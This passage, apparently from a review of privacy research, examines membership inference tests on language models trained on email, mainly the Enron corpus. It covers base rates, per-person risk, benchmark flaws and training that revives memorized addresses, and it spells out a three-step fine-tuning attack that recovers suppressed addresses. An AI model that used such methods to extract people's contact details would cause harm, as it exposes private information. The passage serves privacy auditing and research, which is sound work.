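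The same effect explains some of the missed detections. The high scores of unseen arXiv papers pushed up the common threshold, and shorter documents from other sources scored below it. With a separate threshold for each type of document, detection rose from 3.8% to 16.5% overall and to 52% for Stack Exchange posts. These rates are less certain than the overall one because they are based on few non-members. For a company's mail, the equivalent mistake would be to judge the traders' emails by a threshold set on the legal department's.

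### Why fine-tuned models give stronger signals

Some tests on fine-tuned models have AUCs close to 1, far above anything in these experiments. The clearest reason is repetition. Duan and colleagues note that earlier successes came from models trained for more than ten passes through their data, while developers usually pre-train for about one. Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of repetition while keeping the total amount of training fixed. The AUC was 0.620 for a small model trained on a dataset once, and 0.744 when the same model was trained on half the data twice.

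In the OLMo 2 study, the average effect on arXiv papers grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. Detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. Each number of copies above one had only about 100 pairs, so one or two unseen papers determined the detection threshold in each case.

The size of the dataset also matters, because a model can fit a small dataset more closely than a huge one. Duan and colleagues tested saved copies of Pythia from different points in training. Detection generally improved during the first few thousand steps and then declined as the models saw more data. But detection can also be weaker when the dataset is very small. When Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models for a single pass, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 with far fewer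 or far more. A single pass through a very small dataset probably gives the model too few updates to learn much.

Models also forget documents as training continues. Banaei and colleagues scored their documents at regular intervals during training and found that only 39% of the peak effect remained 4,000 to 6,000 updates after the model trained on a document, and 19% remained after 12,000 to 16,000 updates. Fine-tuning is short and comes near the end, so less later training can overwrite what the model learned from an email. However, 89% of the average effect remained after the researchers put both models through the official process for turning OLMo 2 into a chat assistant.

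Fine-tuning also makes it easier to find a reference model, because the public base model is the target's exact starting point. No equivalent exists for a model trained from scratch. Duan and colleagues tried several unrelated models as references for Pythia and found that most worked badly. They point out that developers working independently collect much of the same text from the web, so another company's model may have been trained on the supposed non-members or on the members.

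Not every model fine-tuned on email is easy to test. Marek and colleagues got the near-perfect AUCs on Enron in experiments with up to 32 passes, whereas Ilić and colleagues could identify few members with confidence after three. If a company made one pass through 100 million emails, as Google could with Spirit's, the results for most single messages might look more like those for pre-training. A phone number that recurs in thousands of signatures would be easier to detect.

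### A test on commercial models

A result from September 2026 seems to contradict this. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) report detecting 42% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over three commercial models released in 2025. The rates were 67% for GPT-5-Chat, 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Their method uses only the models' output text, not token probabilities.

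For each word of a text, the researchers gave the model the preceding words and asked ten times for the next one. They estimated the word's probability from how closely the answers matched it in meaning, and averaged the logarithms over the text to get L₀. Then they did the same with seven non-members placed in front of the text, to get L_non, and with seven members in front, to get L_mem. The score is

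(L_non − L_mem) / L₀

Unfamiliar text at the start of a prompt should disturb a model's predictions more if the model trained on what follows. Testing 240 passages of 32 words took about 240,000 requests to each model and cost between $78 and $267.

The companies don't publish lists of their training texts, so Niu and colleagues had to assume which passages were members. They took the labels from WikiMIA-25, a benchmark that Yi and Li (2026) introduced in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*. It labels Wikipedia events added in 2015 and 2016 as members and events added between March and September 2025 as non-members. Most of the labels may well be right, because developers commonly train on Wikipedia and a model can't have trained on articles written after its data was collected. But the two sets are more than eight years apart, and Das and colleagues identified the same flaw in the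 original WikiMIA. Even a model that had never trained on Wikipedia would predict text about the events of 2016 more easily, because its training data would include news stories and books about them.

The passages placed in front probably make this worse. They come from the same two periods, so they give the model examples of old and new events, and the score then measures which group the tested passage fits better. Niu and colleagues' checks on Pythia, using the original WikiMIA, are consistent with this. The AUC was 0.85 with the added passages, 0.59 without them, and 0.57 when they were replaced with correctly labelled members and non-members from GitHub. The researchers conclude that the added passages must come from a similar source to the tested passage. The GitHub result would also be expected if the method relied on dates, because the GitHub examples carry no information about old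 and new events on Wikipedia.

The 42% therefore can't be taken as a measure of how often someone could tell which texts these models were trained on. Niu and colleagues compare their method only with other membership tests. Running a blind classifier on the same 240 passages would show how much of the result could be obtained without querying the language models, and planting canaries would give membership labels that don't have to be guessed.

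### What a fair comparison on Enron requires

A researcher who controls the fine-tuning can avoid most of these problems by grouping emails that share a thread, a long quotation or most of their wording, then flipping a coin to decide whether each group is used for training or comparison. Flipping a coin for each email would put replies and near copies in both sets.

Grouping also requires deciding what counts as a member. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training texts and found that the tests confidently classified the edited texts as non-members, often more confidently than texts the model had never seen. A forwarded email with a few edits could likewise be classified as a non-member, even if the target model can reproduce the phone number in it. For measuring leakage, it makes more sense to treat the whole group as a member.

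Both sets then need identical processing, including the same treatment of headers, attachments and long messages. Banaei and colleagues trained on papers extracted from LaTeX source and compared them with held-out papers extracted from PDFs. The difference in extraction let the reference model, which had trained on neither set, separate them with an AUC of 0.84. Running the reference model alone on the Enron sets takes little compute and checks for the same problem. If its log-probabilities separate members from non-members, something other than fine-tuning distinguishes them.

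A blind classifier is a useful second check if the researcher trains it on some groups and tests it on others. Its AUC should be near 0.5, and it should detect no more than about 1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, since a handful of telltale emails can distort detection at low false-positive rates without moving the AUC. Setting separate thresholds for short replies, newsletters and contracts would deal with much of the remaining variation.

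Testing whether a model trained on a particular employee's mail is harder. The research corpus has about 150 mailboxes. If the researcher holds out half of them for comparison, that gives 75, and by Cooper and colleagues' rule the strictest false-positive rate the researcher can certify is 1 in 76, or 1.3%. An email between two employees may also be in both their mailboxes. If only one of those mailboxes is in the training data, the researcher has to remove the shared messages from both, and the people who wrote to each other most will lose the most mail.

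## What a score says about the risk to a person

A fair comparison makes the false-positive rate reliable, but the chance that a flagged email was in the training data also depends on what share of the tested emails were in that data.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a test detects 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is about what the two-model ratio achieved on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 in 2022. A member is twice as likely as a non-member to be flagged, so a flag doubles the odds of membership. If half the candidates are members, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and a flagged email has a two-in-three chance of being a member. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:99, and the chance is about one in fifty.

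| Share of candidates that are members | Flagged emails that are members, at a 10% false-positive rate | The same, at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% |
| 1% | 2% | 17% |

(Both columns assume that the test detects 20% of members.)

Researchers usually test equal numbers of members and non-members, so the 50% row describes their experiments. A firm that fine-tunes a model on nine-tenths of its emails is in the 90% row. Anyone who has one of those emails can guess that the model trained on it and be right nine times in ten, so a flag adds little. The absence of a flag adds even less, because when half the candidates are members, 47% of the unflagged emails are still members.

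When few of the tested records are members, meaning they were in the training data, most of those flagged by even a strong test can be non-members. On medical notes, the best result was 60% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. If one note in a hundred were a member, only 38% of the flagged notes would be members. Ivan Habernal, a researcher in Germany, said in a talk that membership inference can provide evidence but not definitive proof, according to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*.

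### Average risk and individual risk

These calculations also assume that the test is equally likely to detect every member. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is far from true for hospital patients. The researchers used seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 diagnostic models, each on a random half of the patients, so every record was in the training data of about 100 of the 200 models.

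This let them calculate a separate AUC for each record *x*. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the models' confidence in the correct diagnosis, on the logarithmic scale that LiRA uses. Then

AUC(x) = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

where "in" refers to the models that trained on the record and "out" to those that did not. The same formula works for the two invented addresses in the earlier LiRA example. The regular address has an AUC of 0.86 and the irregular one an AUC above 0.999, although the target gives both the same probability.

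A patient's score was the highest AUC among that patient's records, since identifying one record is enough to identify the patient. In every dataset, the test performed close to chance across all records but was nearly perfect for a few patients, which the overall AUC didn't show. Taking the highest of several estimates inflates patients' scores a little, but with 200 models the standard error for a record with an AUC near 0.5 is only about 0.04, which can't produce scores of 0.95.

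More powerful models put more people at risk. In one set of skin images, none had an AUC of 0.95 or more under the smallest network, while about one in ten did under a much larger network that processed sharper images. Unusual patients were also overrepresented among the most exposed. Mammograms with findings that suggested cancer were nearly 13 times as common in the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset, even though the models only predicted breast density. In the emergency department data, records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common as expected.

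Knolle and colleagues argue that even the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate doesn't show an individual patient's risk. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

The formula applies to both email and X-rays, and the researchers expect their method to work on generative models with little change. The proportions may not carry over, because they come from small classifiers that trained on each image many times. In the large experiment on web text, where models made a single pass over the data, LiRA's decisions about many individual texts changed with the random order of training examples. An employee with an unusual job or writing style is probably more exposed than a colleague who writes routine messages, but nobody has yet measured this for a mailbox as Knolle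 and colleagues did for patients.

Their figures also apply to an attacker who knows both bell curves for the target record. An attacker with only one reference model doesn't know them and would do worse.

### One person, many emails

The likelihood-ratio test gives each email its own score, and none of these scores measures how exposed a person's home address is. An employee's address may be in her own messages, in replies that quote them, in a colleague's note to a courier and in the personnel department's mail. It is harder for a firm to list all the emails that contain an employee's information than for a hospital to list a patient's records.

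Differential privacy has the same difficulty. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) groups Enron's emails by sender and reports an average of 13.2 per sender, a median of 2 and a maximum of 5,049. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each email therefore becomes a weaker guarantee of ε = 2 for the median sender and ε = 5,049 for the most prolific sender, who gets effectively no protection.

Knolle and colleagues observed this effect at ε = 1 per record, where the test did better on some patients than the guarantee would allow if each patient had only one record. In most of their settings the test stayed within that limit for every patient, so the loosening is often harmless, but they conclude that protecting everyone requires a guarantee per patient rather than per record.

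The equivalent for email is to treat all of a sender's messages as one record, as *Mind the Privacy Unit!* does. This protects people's own messages but not information about them in other people's mail. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, describe an Enron employee who emailed his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. She didn't work at Enron and may never have sent an email in the collection. In another example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting every message Alice wrote, or even her whole conversation with Bob, leaves the news in Bob's messages to Charlie.

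Brown and colleagues conclude that differential privacy gives meaningful protection only to information with clear borders. To protect the wife's number, a developer would have to find every email that mentions it and count them as one record. That is feasible for a number in a standard format, but much harder for a divorce, which people can describe in many different ways.

### Tests aimed at a person or a detail

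Some newer tests change what counts as a member. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether a model trained on any of a person's writing. The attacker needs some of that person's emails, but not the ones in the training data, because the attack relies on the similarity between texts by the same author. This attacker is more realistic, since most people have received email from someone whose other mail they have never seen. The test still only covers authors, so it wouldn't help the employee's wife.

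The entity-level test that Satvaty and colleagues published in November 2025 is closer to what she needs, because it is meant to distinguish the true personal detail in a sentence from a false one of the same type. On the one-billion-parameter model, their best score detected 11% of true details at a 5% false-positive rate.

Satvaty and colleagues also varied the false details. The AUC was 0.64 when the model had never trained on them and 0.61 when it had trained on them in other sentences. Most of the signal remained when the model had trained on both the true and the false details, so the score reflects a link between a detail and its sentence. However, the test most easily identified details from short lists, such as a person's sex, a compass direction or a currency, and confirming one of these usually reveals much less than confirming a phone number.

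The test defines membership by one sentence. If an address appears in 200 emails, the attacker has to choose one as the template, and the score doesn't combine the evidence from the rest.

In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) test whether a model trained on any information about a person, rather than on a particular sentence. They give the model a name and 20 related names or terms, ask who the person is, and repeat the question with the clues reordered or some left out. If the model trained on information about the person, its answers should agree with one another. The test needs only the text of the answers and at most 25 questions per person. On OpenLLaMA, an open model with seven billion parameters, the test reached an AUC of 0.97.

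This figure probably depends heavily on the choice of comparison people. The members were subjects of Wikipedia pages, with clues from their own pages. For non-members, the researchers joined the first half of one person's name to the second half of another's and took each clue from a different page. A reader who had heard of none of these people could often tell the groups apart, because only the members' clues fit together. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, sometimes answered that the clues looked like a random assortment. A fair test would use real people who are absent from the training data, each with clues that belong together. Without such a test, the 0.97 is weak evidence about the risk to an ordinary employee, who may appear in the training data only through a signature and a few meeting invitations.

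### One model at one moment

All of these tests measure a model as it is on the day of the test. Developers keep training models after that, and two studies from 2026 show that later training can bring back personal details that a model had seldom or never produced.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three language models with reinforcement learning, which has a model generate answers and rewards the good ones. The training set was 1,052 factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. It contained no email addresses, although one question asked for a person's birthday. Before and after training, the researchers asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron corpus, excluding addresses that could be derived from the person's name using any of six common patterns. They also asked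 the models to list any Enron addresses they could.

| Model | Of 200 addresses, recovered before | Recovered after | Real addresses listed before | Listed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

The models never produced any of the 100 made-up addresses that the researchers used as decoys, and the share of DeepSeek's listed addresses that were real stayed at 82%, so the models were not simply inventing more addresses. Refusals also changed little. DeepSeek refused 8.8% of the requests both before and after, though refusals fell by about five percentage points for each of the other two models. Scores on a short general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only refusals and general ability would not have noticed a problem.

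The size of the increase is less certain. Zhang and Mireshghallah report the version of each model that recovered the most addresses, which biases the result towards a large effect. The decoys contain arbitrary digits, so no model could have guessed them, whereas a model might guess some of the real addresses even without the six patterns. A better comparison would use real Enron-style addresses that the models had never trained on.

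Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, provide such a comparison with much smaller models. They took 3,000 pairs of names and addresses from Enron's mail and used 100 as targets. Each of six models learned the targets and then trained on Wikipedia text, after which it produced fewer of them. The attacker receives the model at this point and has no real addresses. The attack has three steps:

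1. Ask the model for the email addresses of various people, and collect its answers, right or wrong.
2. Keep the 50 answers to which the model gives the highest probability per token.
3. Fine-tune the model on those 50 with LoRA.

This raised the number of targets recovered by 6 to 21, depending on the model, with the largest gain on GPT-2 Medium, from 42 to 63. When the people in the first step were all outside the original 3,000, the number still rose to 57 on average. The researchers then applied the same added parameters to a version of GPT-2 Medium that had never trained on the targets, and it recovered 13 both before and after. About 13 of the addresses can therefore be guessed without training on them, and the gain depends on the earlier training.

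The attack worked equally well when the researchers shuffled the names in the questions. This suggests that the model still had the information it needed to answer correctly, and that the extra fine-tuning mostly restores its tendency to answer such questions with an address. The attack was much weaker when names and addresses were paired at random, so the result may not apply to a private address that is unrelated to its owner's name. Fine-tuning also produced almost no gain after the researchers had trained the model to suppress the targets.

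Both studies count recovered addresses, so they don't show whether likelihood-ratio scores computed beforehand would have identified the addresses that were later recovered. They do show that an auditor should test the old emails after an update. The factual questions contained no Enron mail, so testing the model only on the new training data would have missed the leak. The same applies to the earlier experiment in which easy examples made a model memorize rare numbers.

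The same model can leak different amounts of personal information depending on how it is deployed. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, put GPT-J and two Pythia models behind a chatbot that looked up Wikipedia passages before each reply, and tried to obtain Enron contact details in ten-turn conversations. The chatbot disclosed between 3.6 and 4.9 times as many contact details when it kept the conversation history as when it cleared the history after every turn. An email's likelihood-ratio score would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the target model, the reference model and the text.

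They did not count details already in the model's input. This removed 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks, so the counting rule matters for anyone who measures leakage this way.

### Who can run the test

The likelihood-ratio test requires the target model's token probabilities, a suitable reference model and the exact text of the email. Zhu and Yang point out that many commercial services return only text. A firm that tests its own model has all three, so the test suits an internal audit better than an attack by an outsider.

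An attacker must already have the text to run the test, which also limits the harm. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced the problem for machine learning, considered an attacker who knows the full record. For email, that usually means the sender, a recipient or someone who has broken into a mailbox, all of whom can already read any phone number in the message. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) therefore holds that detecting membership does not by itself indicate a privacy risk. The paper considers it far more concerning if an attacker can succeed with much less information about the person.

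Knolle and colleagues found that some patients in the emergency department data remained easy to identify when the attacker had only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. They also attacked two public X-ray models with a single downloaded reference model, which takes no special hardware, and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. But the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so these figures may partly reflect how well each model had learned its own hospital's images.

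### What harm requires beyond membership

Sometimes membership in the training data is itself sensitive, as with a model trained only on data from cancer patients. The same would be true of a model fine-tuned only on emails to an addiction helpline. For a model trained on all of a large company's email, membership reveals little more than that someone there sent or received the message.

In other cases, the harm depends on who learns what. Brown and colleagues use Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is and under what terms it was shared. Suppose a model helps Enron's benefits department fill in insurance forms and correctly completes the wife's social security number. That is roughly what her husband intended. If the same model completes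 it for a trader on another floor, it is a serious breach. The number has the same likelihood-ratio score in both cases. A firm's switchboard number and an employee's home number might also have the same score, though only the home number is private.

The Enron corpus is a difficult case because its emails have been public since 2003, so one could argue that a model trained on them can do no further harm. Brown and colleagues reply that text can be available without its writers having intended it to be public, and that a language model can make it searchable in new ways. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people wrote for public use. That would rule out even a model that only the benefits department can use, which seems stricter than their own account of context requires.

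Privacy harms can also come from sources other than training data. Niloofar Mireshghallah, who led the 2022 studies that used the likelihood-ratio test on medical notes and on fine-tuning methods, has since argued that the field pays too much attention to memorization. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) classified 1,322 papers on privacy in AI from the previous decade and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or with cryptographic protection of users' chats. Less than 8% dealt with the other dangers they list, such as agents that pass on a user's documents and models that infer where a photograph was taken. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page. Pet names are common answers to password recovery questions. A membership test would not detect this, because the tool found the name online while answering.

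### Comparing models and training choices

The test can still compare two models. If a firm fine-tunes the same base model on the same mail in two ways, the base rate, the likely attackers and the sensitivity of the emails are the same for both. If the test shows 80% detection with one method and 20% with the other, the firm has a good reason to prefer the second, even if it can't say how much harm either would cause. Waiting to count actual harms instead would work poorly, because a firm may never learn that someone obtained an address from its model.

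In the medical study, stronger differential privacy lowered the patients' risk, and larger networks raised the number of highly exposed patients, often tenfold. A hospital can use both findings to choose a model without estimating how much a disclosure would harm a patient.

A comparison can still mislead if the two methods leak in different ways. On court cases, scrubbing names from the text left the membership test working well but stopped almost all recovery of personal details, while differential privacy did the reverse. Results may also change with the amount of training. In tests by Satvaty and colleagues, the one-billion-parameter model was the most exposed after one and two passes through the training data, but by the fourth, larger models were more exposed. A firm should therefore compare models at the size and number of passes it plans to use, and score leaks of personal details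 as well as of whole emails.

Knolle and colleagues recommend reporting the risk for each person, which would also make these comparisons more relevant to employees. For each training method, a firm could report how many employees have an AUC above 0.95 instead of a single overall AUC. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Most of the networks tested on the seven medical datasets were small, so all those experiments would take about 900 hours on a single high-end processor. Training 200 versions of a model with billions of parameters would take far longer, and the researchers leave approximations that need less computation to future work.
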